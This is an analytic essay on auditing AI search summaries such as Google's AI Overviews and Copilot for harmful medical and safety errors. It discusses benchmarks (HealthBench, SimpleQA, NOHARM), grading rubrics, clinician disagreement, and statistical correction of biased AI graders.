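People search for household hazards at a fairly steady rate, so a click log is a better starting point than a list of trending searches. Searches from a panel would be more realistic, but there would be far too few of them. If one search in 10,000 were about a household emergency, the 68,879 searches in Pew's panel would include about 7 such searches. At the same rate, the ORCAS click log would contain about 1,000 distinct queries about household emergencies.

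An auditor could search ORCAS for terms such as "carbon monoxide", "bleach", "generator" and "raw chicken", then read the results and remove irrelevant ones, such as song titles. Keeping only questions, as Hu and colleagues did, would be a mistake. Someone whose alarm is sounding may type "co alarm 4 beeps", and a list of complete sentences would overstate how often such a person sees an overview. The auditor should sample questions and fragments separately and report a trigger rate and an error rate for each. Autocomplete suggestions could supply queries about hazards newer than the log, such as fires in recent e-bike models.

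Trending lists suit audits of emergency answers because they contain real queries from people in danger, in their own languages. In Urman and colleagues' archive, tsunami warnings made up much of the weather-related trending in Japan, and air raid alerts and power cuts were prominent in Ukraine. Half of all surges last less than 3.3 hours, however, and Xu and colleagues exported their list once a day, so many surges had probably ended by the time they sent the query. An auditor of emergency answers would have to check the list at least hourly and send the queries at once, since an overview that is correct the next morning may have been wrong while the warning was in force.

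Neither list is likely to contain many queries about private emergencies, such as a toddler swallowing a particular brand of descaler, because too few people type the same words for the query to trend or pass a privacy filter. To find these queries, auditors need help from people who hear about such accidents directly, such as poison control centre staff.

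## Audits that use expert-written questions

A search log contains real queries but no correct answers, so an auditor has to work out what a good answer to each query would say. Alternatively, the auditor can use questions that experts wrote along with an answer key. This makes grading faster and more consistent, and the experts can include private emergencies that a log would leave out. But people rarely phrase searches the way experts phrase test questions, and nobody knows how often each question comes up in real life.

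Two large audits of AI Overviews took their questions from existing benchmarks. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 medical questions from HealthBench. Oumi used the trivia questions in SimpleQA for its New York Times study.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test how well chatbots handle health conversations. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. The rest came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from health questions that people often search for on Google.

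Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of things an answer should and should not say. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points in one rubric, and recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one loses 8 points in another. An answer's score is its total points divided by the sum of the rubric's positive points. Some rubrics also include some of the 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated and which apply to many conversations.

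An invented rubric for a missed dose of warfarin shows how the scoring works:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says to take the dose if it is still the same day | +6 |
| Says to tell the clinic about the missed dose | +4 |
| Lists the warning signs of a blood clot | +5 |
| Says when to call for urgent help | +5 |
| Recommends doubling the next dose | −8 |

A summary that meets only the first two criteria contains nothing false but earns 10 of 20 points (50%), while one that meets all five earns 12 points (60%) even though it recommends a dangerous dose. Auditors therefore can't treat a rubric score as a safety rate and have to look at the negative criteria separately.

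The points also depend on the physicians' judgment. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for giving no explicit reason for weighting one item above another and for not formally linking its criteria to medical guidelines.

### What Google returned

Agnoli and colleagues kept HealthBench questions that were in English and described a health problem, and dropped administrative tasks such as writing up a patient note. Half of the remaining questions had at least 31 words, and the longest had 899. The researchers sent the questions to Google unedited on September 16–18, 2026. When a conversation had several user messages, they joined them into one query.

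An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions. This is higher than any of the trigger rates from typed queries, which is unsurprising because long queries and questions trigger more summaries. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 then graded 3,474 of the overviews against their rubrics, with these results:

| Measure | Overviews with such criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accuracy points earned | 3,016 | 54.2% |
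| Share of completeness points earned | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Referred the user to care with suitable urgency | 413 | 94.9% |
| Contained no factually incorrect information | 861 | 93.4% |
| Contained a claim the physicians had flagged as inaccurate or potentially harmful | 2,065 | 22.2% |

Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and stated errors accounted for 11%, or about 5 of the 46 percentage points. The accuracy score therefore doesn't mean that 46% of what the overviews said was wrong.

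The overviews scored low on completeness partly because they averaged 283 words, slightly fewer than the chatbot answers for which the physicians wrote their rubrics. A short answer may be better for someone in a hurry, provided it keeps the essential warning. The completeness score doesn't show whether an overview left out a warning or a minor detail.

The result for emergencies is encouraging, but about 21 of the 413 overviews did not refer the user appropriately, a failure rate of about 5% (95% interval about 3.3% to 7.6%). The test may also have been easier than real life, because a search like "chest feels tight" gives Google much less information than a paragraph describing the symptoms.

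### The errors that physicians expected

For 2,065 of the graded overviews, the rubric listed at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid. About 458 of these overviews (22.2%) contained such a claim. One such claim was a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could cause toxicity within days.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 93.4% of overviews passed the check for factually incorrect information. The two figures cover different sets of questions, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because 28% of the overviews that passed the general check also made a claim that a physician had warned against. A grader applying the general criterion has to notice an error without help, whereas a specific criterion describes the error, so the grader only has to recognise it. For example, blood tests every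 two weeks sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know how quickly the drug becomes toxic.

An auditor who only asks a language model whether an answer contains anything false is therefore likely to miss dangerous errors. GPT-4.1 may also have reported some of the claims it was told to look for when they were absent. Agnoli and colleagues confirmed that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but they tested this only on the 34 consensus criteria, and the 22.2% figure depends on criteria written for individual questions. The most useful next step would be for clinicians to read the 458 overviews.

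### Why 22.2% is not the rate for health searches

The denominator excludes questions for which the physicians named no such claim. The same 458 overviews are 13.2% of all overviews graded. Neither percentage includes errors the physicians did not anticipate, so the total share of overviews with errors could be higher.

The flagged claims also vary in seriousness. The category covers anything inaccurate or potentially harmful, and nobody has published how many of the 458 overviews contained a dangerous error.

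The largest problem is that the questions are not a sample of real searches. HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes, and the rate varied from 13.0% for emergency referrals to 35.4% for questions that test whether an answer has the right level of detail. A different mix of themes would have produced a different overall rate. If one in 20 real health searches could lead to an error of the kind the physicians described, and overviews made that error 22.2% of the time, the errors would affect 1.1% of health searches. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and no published data give the real one.

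Other health benchmarks have similar gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined 18,707 consumer queries from six widely used benchmarks and found poor coverage of areas such as managing chronic disease and mental health crises. An auditor could avoid some of these problems by drawing queries from a search log and asking clinicians to list the dangerous claims for each one before anyone sees the summaries. This would take more of the clinicians' time, but the results would apply to queries people have typed.

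### Shorter questions, similar scores

Agnoli and colleagues repeated their main analyses on the 1,714 questions that were a single message of at most 44 words. The overviews earned 39.6% of the accuracy and completeness points, compared with 39.3% on the full set. The share of overviews that cited no sources was 5.8%, compared with 9.4% on the full set.

The very long questions therefore did not cause the low scores. But 44 words is still long for a search. Only 6.5% of the trending queries that Xu and colleagues collected had six or more words. The published results for the short questions also don't include the rate of flagged claims, although anyone could calculate it from the released dataset.

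Scores depended much more on how the physicians wrote the rubric. Overviews earned 76.7% of the accuracy and completeness points when the rubric had two or three criteria, and 35.7% when it had eight or more. Consensus criteria made up 57% of the relevant items in the shortest rubrics and 9% in the longest. Overviews met 91% of the consensus criteria and 43% of those written for a particular question. An audit that relied on general criteria would have given the same overviews much higher scores.

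### Supported answers were no more accurate

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of an overview's statements that its sources supported and the overview's score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews with sources scored 39.2%, and those without any scored 40.4%.

The researchers suggest that the cited pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, that Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or that Google may generate an answer first and then find links for it. They can't tell from their data which of these explanations are correct.

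The correlation may also be weak because most of the lost points were for missing content, and a grounding check covers only what a summary does say. The measurement was imprecise too, with only about four checkable statements per cited overview, and random errors of this kind push a correlation towards zero. For the short questions, the correlation was still only 0.06.

Checking whether cited sources support an answer can't replace checking the medical advice itself. That support still matters to readers who want to verify an answer, but few try. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked a cited source on just 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview.

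### Trivia with an answer key

SimpleQA makes grading much easier because each of its 4,326 questions has one short answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Paid trainers wrote questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and a second trainer had to reach the same answer independently. The trainer who wrote a question also read four answers to it from OpenAI's models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong.

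This selection made the questions hard for a model working from memory, and GPT-4o answered only 38% correctly. They are easier for a search engine because OpenAI required sources from at least two websites for every answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, accuracy in Oumi's test rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that lacked full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 39%.

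Google's summaries may not have become less faithful to their sources. Oumi checked each claim against the passage a link pointed to, and it included only queries for which it could find all of those passages. If Google began linking to shorter passages between the two rounds, measured support would fall even if the full pages supported the summaries just as well.

SimpleQA also misses two kinds of error that matter for safety. The first is a wrong detail that nobody asked about. Search Engine Land describes an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. If the question was only about his age at death, Oumi's scoring rule would count that overview as correct.

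SimpleQA also can't reveal errors caused by outdated information, because OpenAI accepted only questions whose answers don't change. The Miami Herald article describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview told him there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, above a link to a news article about it. The same failure could be dangerous with a product recall or an evacuation order.

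### Google's objections

Google complained that the study's benchmark contains errors, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for.

The first complaint has some merit. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for example because reputable sources disagreed. If the overviews answered all of these correctly but Oumi marked them wrong, the real error rate in February would have been about 6% instead of 9%. The share of faulty questions could also be higher than 3%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions. When the researchers checked the answers to 1,218 questions, they removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. But they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a faulty reference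 answer makes a correct model look wrong. The share of faulty questions in the full benchmark is therefore probably lower than 12%.

Oumi's reply that Gemini models get similar scores on both versions is weaker than it looks, because the scores are similar as a result of two changes to the benchmark that nearly cancelled out. Haas and colleagues report that correcting and removing doubtful answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. Dropping the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6, close to its score of 55.1 on the original benchmark.

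Faulty questions are a poor explanation for the improvement from 85% to 91%, since Oumi used the same benchmark both times.

The complaint about AI grading matters less for judging whether an answer is correct than for judging whether a source supports it. Comparing a short answer with a key is easy, and Wei and colleagues disagreed with their automatic grader on only 2 of the 300 answers they read. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes more judgment, and Oumi describes only small checks by hand, including one that covered 25 overviews.

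Google is right that few people search for the winner of an engineering award. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) reports that Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called this objection "somewhat valid" but stressed the need for outside evaluations. Google's own benchmark also includes questions few people would search for, such as the longitude of Lilongwe in decimal format.

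The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* also objects that the study did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. A 9% error rate could be better or worse than what users would have managed without the overviews. A fair test would give the same questions to people with and without the overviews and compare their answers.

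### From 9% to 225 billion

The New York Times wrote that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) estimates 225 billion wrong answers a year by multiplying 5 trillion searches by the share that show a summary (half) and the share of summaries that contain an error (9%).

The number of searches is the most reliable figure, since the reports give it as a minimum. The estimate that half of them show a summary is probably too high. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* puts the share at about 18% for its panel of users. Searchlab (2026), a marketing agency, lists estimates from 16% to 48%.

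The 9% error rate is the least certain assumption, because nobody has measured the rate for everyday queries. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions. The 6% rate allows for faulty reference answers, and the 1% rate is hypothetical, for easier questions.

| Searches with a summary | Summaries that are wrong | Wrong summaries a year | Wrong summaries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
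| 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 18% | 9% | 81 billion | 9 million |
| 18% | 6% | 54 billion | 6 million |
| 18% | 1% | 9 billion | 1 million |

The figure of 225 billion is therefore unreliable, but Google probably does show billions of wrong summaries a year. If 18% of searches bring up a summary, fewer than about 1 summary in 900 would have to be wrong for the total to fall below 1 billion. These totals don't measure how many of the wrong summaries are dangerous.

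Some reports also mention that Google's own tests found incorrect information in 28% of Gemini 3's answers. That figure is for the model without search, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 9%.

### Why unsupported rates range from 11% to 53%

Three audits have measured how often AI Overviews make claims that their sources don't support:

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
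|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | SimpleQA | HealthBench |
| Unit | Single fact | Claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Text checked | All pages cited in the overview | Linked passages | Pages cited for that statement |
| Grader | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Without support | 11% | 33% | 53% |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, but their own data imply that this explains only a small part of the difference. The unsupported share was 48% for questions with the shortest rubrics and 54% for those with the longest. Subject matter doesn't explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues found that only about 5% of claims in health overviews lacked support.

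HallOumi, the grader in the HealthBench audit, was stricter than the people who checked its grades. Correcting for this lowers the unsupported share from 53% to about 43%.

The result also depends on how many of the cited pages each claim is checked against. If an overview makes a claim in its second paragraph and the only page that supports it is cited in the fourth, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. Their stricter rule suits a reader who clicks the link next to a sentence and expects to find the evidence there. But it leaves out the 4,996 factual statements that had no link. Counting those as unsupported would raise the unsupported share from 53% to 67%.

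Larger units can also raise the rate of unsupported content. If each fact has an independent 89% chance of being supported, a sentence that combines three facts has only a 70% chance of being fully supported. That alone would produce a gap about as large as the one between Xu and colleagues' rate and Oumi's. Agnoli and colleagues used an even larger unit, the paragraph, but they counted a paragraph as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were, which lowers the rate.

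The results of the first two audits are much closer when the unit is the whole summary. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of overviews were fully supported, and Oumi found that 44% of the correct ones were. The similarity may be partly luck, since the audits differed so much in other ways.

The audits also differ in which sentences they check. One overview in the HealthBench audit told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that instruction. Xu and colleagues' software checked only factual claims, so it may have skipped instructions like this one. This possible gap is a good reason not to treat 11% as the best estimate for health and safety.

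Both university teams have published their data and code. Running one team's checker on the other team's overviews would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

### Are the cited sources better or worse?

The same two teams appear to disagree about source quality. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible websites than the first page of results, while Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages were of lower quality than ordinary results.

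The main difference is in the comparison. Xu and colleagues used every link on the first page, and half of those links led to social media and other user-generated content. Agnoli and colleagues used only the top five results, without videos. Xu and colleagues also tried narrower comparisons, using a credibility score from 0 to 1:

| Ordinary results included | Credibility of overview sources minus that of ordinary results |
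|---|---|
| Top 1 | −0.037 |
| Top 3 | −0.017 |
| Top 5 | −0.006 |
| Top 10 | +0.034 |
| Whole first page | +0.110 |

Overviews cite better sources than the first page of search results as a whole, but slightly worse ones than the top five results, which people are most likely to read.

The teams also measured different things. Xu and colleagues rated whole websites, using a score built from ratings of news sites. The score covered 60% of the overviews' links and 49% of the links on the first page. Agnoli and colleagues checked individual pages for signs of quality, such as a named medical author, a date and a disclosure of funding. Ordinary results did better on four of the six measures, but the differences were small. For example, 64% of ordinary results and 59% of cited pages met the test for medical authority. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results and 4.7% of the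 overviews' citations, while WebMD supplied 1.4% of the results and 2.0% of the citations.

The disagreement hardly matters to an auditor looking for dangerous errors, because the two page-quality scores had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.05 with the accuracy and completeness of the overviews. Reputable links are therefore weak evidence that an overview's advice is safe.

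## Deciding whether an answer is wrong and how harmful it is

To decide whether an AI search summary is wrong, an auditor has to compare its advice with some standard, and the choice of standard can change the verdict. The auditor also has to judge how much harm a wrong answer could do and check how reliable the graders are, whether they are clinicians or software.

### What to compare an answer with

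| Standard | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Advice that departs from accepted practice | Countries differ, guidelines go out of date, and many household questions have none |
| Systematic reviews | Claims that a treatment works when trials show otherwise | Trials conflict or don't exist, and few reviews cover what to do in an emergency |
| Physician rubrics | Missing warnings, and errors that the physicians foresaw | Errors that nobody foresaw |
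| Expert panels | Harm that depends on how a patient would react | Experts disagree, and their time is expensive |
| Cited pages | Invented or misattributed claims | A false page supports a false claim |

An auditor who judges answers against official guidelines has to choose which country's guidelines to use. Britain's Food Standards Agency tells pregnant women that they can eat runny eggs stamped with the British Lion mark, while the US Food and Drug Administration advises them to cook eggs until the yolk is firm. A summary that allows runny eggs could therefore be right for a user in Britain but dangerously wrong for one in the US. Screening advice also differs. Britain's National Health Service invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50, but an American expert panel recommends it every two years from 40.

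The safest rule is to judge answers by the guidelines of the place where the auditor sends the query, and to record separately any summary that gives another country's advice without naming that country. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, which used Thai drug questions, found that all three chatbots did poorly on pharmacy law and on which forms of a drug are available. The right answers to such questions often differ between countries.

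Some auditors check answers against a trusted website, but they disagree about which websites to trust. *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google* (Smick, Ayoola and colleagues, 2026) put every .com website in the lowest of three tiers. *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues) took its correct answers from drugs.com, a peer-reviewed drug information site. The chatbot it tested also cited drugs.com more than any other site, with 25.8% of all citations. An answer copied from drugs.com would have counted as accurate even if the site was wrong.

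### 180 questions about supplements

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, tested Microsoft Copilot in Japanese between July and September 2023. They asked whether each of Japan's 30 best-selling supplements was effective against cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure. They put these 180 questions to each of Copilot's three response modes at the time, producing 540 answers.

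Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition publishes collections of research on each supplement, from meta-analyses to animal experiments, but doesn't give a verdict. To set the ground truth, two physicians therefore wrote rules for classing each pair of supplement and condition as effective, uncertain or ineffective based on the evidence. Only three of the 180 pairs were classed as effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure.

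The "uncertain" class is needed because the evidence on some questions is unsettled. Studies of glucosamine for joint health conflict, and so do the meta-analyses that pool them. With only two classes, the physicians would have had to mark an answer wrong even if it accurately described this conflict.

The same physicians then classed Copilot's answers:

| Mode | Effective | Uncertain | Ineffective | Matched the evidence |
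|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 29.4% | 47.2% | 23.3% | 36.1% |
| Balanced | 47.8% | 30.0% | 22.2% | 31.7% |
| Precise | 45.0% | 30.6% | 24.4% | 31.7% |

The differences in accuracy between the modes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Overall, 33.1% of the answers matched the evidence, about the same as picking one of the three verdicts at random. Copilot called a supplement effective in 220 answers. At most nine of these could be correct (three pairs in three modes), so at least 211 were wrong.

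These results don't give a rate of dangerous errors, because some mistakes, such as calling an ineffective constipation remedy "uncertain", would hurt few people. The most worrying answers are the 15 that called a supplement effective against cancer and the 31 that called one effective against diabetes, because a reader might delay or stop treatment. All 46 were wrong, and they make up 26% of the answers about those two diseases.

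An audit that checked Copilot's answers only against the pages they cited would have made Copilot look much better. The researchers found a citation that didn't support its claim in about 10% of the answers, but only 33% of all answers were correct. More than half of the answers therefore passed the citation check and still reached the wrong verdict. The researchers classed 72.7% of the citations as unverified sources, most of them blogs and similar websites.

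Some answers were hard to classify. Copilot's positive answers often opened with a flat "yes" and ended with doubts, while its negative answers often added that the supplement might still have some benefit. An auditor has to decide beforehand whether to grade the opening or the whole answer. For safety, it makes sense to grade both, since some people read only the opening.

Microsoft has since merged the three modes, so the percentages apply to a version that no longer exists. The method would work just as well on a current search engine.

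### How likely the harm is and how bad it would be

A single harm score combines the likelihood of harm with its extent. Suppose one summary recommends too much of a mild laxative, and another leaves out the risk of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. The first would probably cause a few hours of discomfort. The second would leave many readers unharmed but could kill a few. If both get a medium score, auditors can't tell from the scores which summary needs urgent attention.

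Andrikyan and colleagues rated accuracy and harm separately in an early audit of Bing's chatbot, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2024. In April 2023, they asked it ten common patient questions about each of the 50 drugs most often prescribed to American outpatients. Of the 484 answers they could check for accuracy, 26% contained at least one statement that didn't fully match drugs.com.

Seven medication safety experts then rated 20 of the 500 answers on both scales. On the extent scale, 22% of the ratings were "death or severe harm", 42% were "mild or moderate harm" and 36% were "no harm". On the likelihood scale, 3% were high, 29% medium, 34% low and 34% none.

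The 22% applies only to the 20 answers that the researchers chose from the 500 for their low accuracy, low completeness or apparent risk. Nobody rated the other 480 for harm. If experts had found no severe harm in them, the share across all 500 would be about 0.9%, but it could be higher. BMJ Group's press release explains the selection, but opens with a warning about "a considerable number" of wrong or potentially harmful answers.

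A panel can also notice harm that comparing facts would miss. When asked about interactions with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, the chatbot replied that 295 drugs were known to interact with it and that some interactions could be life-threatening. Andrikyan and colleagues point out that such an answer might frighten patients into not taking their medicine.

Omissions were a bigger problem than false statements. The average answer scored 89% for accuracy and 77% for completeness, but completeness fell to 23% for the question about what to consider when taking the drug. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* also found that Copilot and Gemini gave highly accurate but only moderately complete answers.

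### Severe harm in NOHARM

An auditor can also rate the severity of possible errors before collecting answers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this for 100 cases based on real questions physicians sent to specialists. They also wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 actions that an answer might recommend, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.

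Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 or leaving out one rated 9 is a severe error. The error is moderate for ratings of 2 and 8, and mild for 3 and 7. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain, so neither recommending them nor leaving them out counts as harm.

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the extreme rating; otherwise, it gets a lower level. This rule prevents one alarmed physician from inflating the results, but it can also understate how harmful some errors are. If each physician independently had an 80% chance of recognising a severe error as severe, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

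Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. However, the researchers counted ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreeing with each other, although these stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. The 95.5% figure is therefore good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful a mistake would be.

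The researchers tested 20 chat models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Each system made a potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

There were many omissions partly because the benchmark requires a complete specialist consultation. Many of the missing actions involved counselling or follow-up, and the grading software often counted an action as missing if an answer only implied it.

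NOHARM didn't test search summaries, and its questions came from physicians instead of the public, so its error rates don't apply to AI Overviews. Its method is still useful for search audits. For the query about a carbon monoxide alarm, clinicians could rate leaving out "leave the building" as a severe error, and a grader would then check every summary for that advice.

### Why clinicians disagree

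When dangerous answers are rare, a simple percentage can make agreement between reviewers look better than it is. Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 summaries and each flags five as dangerous, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the summaries, even though they disagree about every flagged one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

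Each clinician calls 95% of the summaries safe, so chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement (0.95² + 0.05²). The clinicians agreed on only 90%, so kappa is slightly below zero. If three of their five flags had matched, they would have agreed on 96 of the 100 summaries, and kappa would be 0.58.

A low agreement score can partly reflect a lack of variety in the answers. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli and colleagues compared their software with human coders on whether a web page presented itself as a supplement to a doctor's care. The two agreed on 86% of the pages, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.26 because most pages passed. In the study by Smick and colleagues, 87% of the accuracy ratings that four cancer specialists gave GPT-4 were one of the top two scores out of six, but the specialists' consistency was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

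Physicians also disagree for other reasons. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause.

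Physicians disagreed most often when the question was unclear or incomplete. In a subset of 8,526 cases, they disagreed on 28.0% of those where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medical evidence and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Search queries often lack context. Someone who types "ibuprofen dose" doesn't mention their age, kidney disease or other medicines, so two clinicians judging the answer may be picturing different patients.

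An auditor can reduce this problem by describing the patient in the grading instructions or having clinicians grade the same summary for both a healthy adult and a parent asking about a toddler. Some disagreement will remain, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

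Many audits settle disagreements by discussion and publish only the result. Publishing the range would be more informative. If 12 of 1,000 summaries are considered dangerous by all three clinicians, and 40 by at least one, readers should see both 1.2% and 4%.

### When a model agrees with physicians

Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 3,000 answers from chat models. They used macro-F1, which measures how well a grader identifies both the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

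This result supports using GPT-4.1 in place of an additional physician for the kind of criteria tested. It doesn't show that the model's verdicts are correct, because a grader can match physicians as well as they match one another even if they all make many mistakes. The test also excluded criteria written for a single question, which made up 85% of the criteria GPT-4.1 applied to AI Overviews.

Two graders can both pass this test and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the model Gemma-4-31B also agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.698 versus 0.672). But Gemma scored one chat model 6.9 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1 did, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. A search engine could therefore appear to improve only because the auditor changed graders.

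Harm scores from models may be even less reliable than yes-or-no verdicts. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research by Nasser in which different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042), although each model was consistent with itself.

### Correcting a biased grader

If an auditor knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall rate. Agnoli and colleagues did this for HallOumi, the classifier they used to check grounding. Human coders checked 100 statements that the classifier had also judged:

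| | Classifier: supported | Classifier: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| People: not supported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The classifier correctly labelled 51 of the 67 supported statements (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and 30 of the 33 unsupported statements (a specificity of 90.9%). It labelled 16 supported statements as unsupported but only 3 unsupported statements as supported, so its overall support rate was too low.

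The correction follows from counting the two ways in which a statement can end up labelled "supported". Let t be the true share of supported statements. The classifier correctly accepts some of these, and wrongly accepts some of the rest, so

observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives

t = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

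Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. The classifier found support for 47.1% of the full set of 12,175 statements. The corrected share is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%.

The 95% interval for the corrected share is 45.3% to 68.6%, compared with 46.1% to 48.2% for the observed rate. It is wider because the correction depends on a sensitivity estimated from 67 statements and a specificity estimated from 33. If the classifier had wrongly accepted four unsupported statements instead of three, the corrected share would have been 54.7%. The formula also divides by 0.67, which makes every error about 1.5 times as large.

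*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty from both samples. Under this formula, about 98% of the variance in these figures comes from the 100 hand-checked statements. Running the classifier on another million statements would therefore hardly narrow the interval, but having people check 400 statements instead of 100 would roughly halve it. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then checking more of whichever kind of statement, right or wrong, contributes more to the uncertainty.

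The interval doesn't include every source of error. Only one coder checked each of the 100 statements, so the correction counts any mistake by that coder as correct. It also assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in the rest of the data as in those statements. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger hand-checked sample narrows the interval but doesn't remove this assumption. If a classifier makes more mistakes on dosage tables than on ordinary sentences, a check that includes few tables will give the wrong correction for an audit with many.

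### When dangerous errors are rare

The same formula works for dangerous errors if sensitivity means the share of dangerous answers that the grader flags, and specificity means the share of safe answers that it passes. But it becomes fragile when few answers are dangerous. Suppose a model flags 2% of summaries and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. The corrected rate then depends almost entirely on specificity:

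| Specificity | Corrected rate of dangerous errors |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | −0.6% |
| 98.0% | 0% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 1.3% |

The first result is impossible and would mean the specificity estimate was too low. Clinicians would have to check roughly 3,000 safe summaries to measure a specificity of about 98% to within half a percentage point.

A grader with low sensitivity can make dangerous answers seem rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. If a grader with a sensitivity of 20% raised no false alarms and flagged 10% of answers, the true rate of dangerous answers would be 50%. Such a grader would also have about an 11% chance of flagging nothing in a set of 50 answers, ten of which were dangerous.

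The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add to 1, because the grader is then no better than chance and the formula divides by zero. The interval can widen sharply as the sum approaches 1 (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For rare dangerous errors, clinicians should therefore check the flagged answers and read a random sample of the others, instead of relying on a formula to correct the model's count.

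## How answers change with wording, place, language and time

A grader can judge only the answer that the auditor saved, but another user who sends the same query may see a different one. Answers can vary with the wording of the query, the user's location and language, and the date, and they can vary even when all of these stay the same.

### One answer is one draw from many

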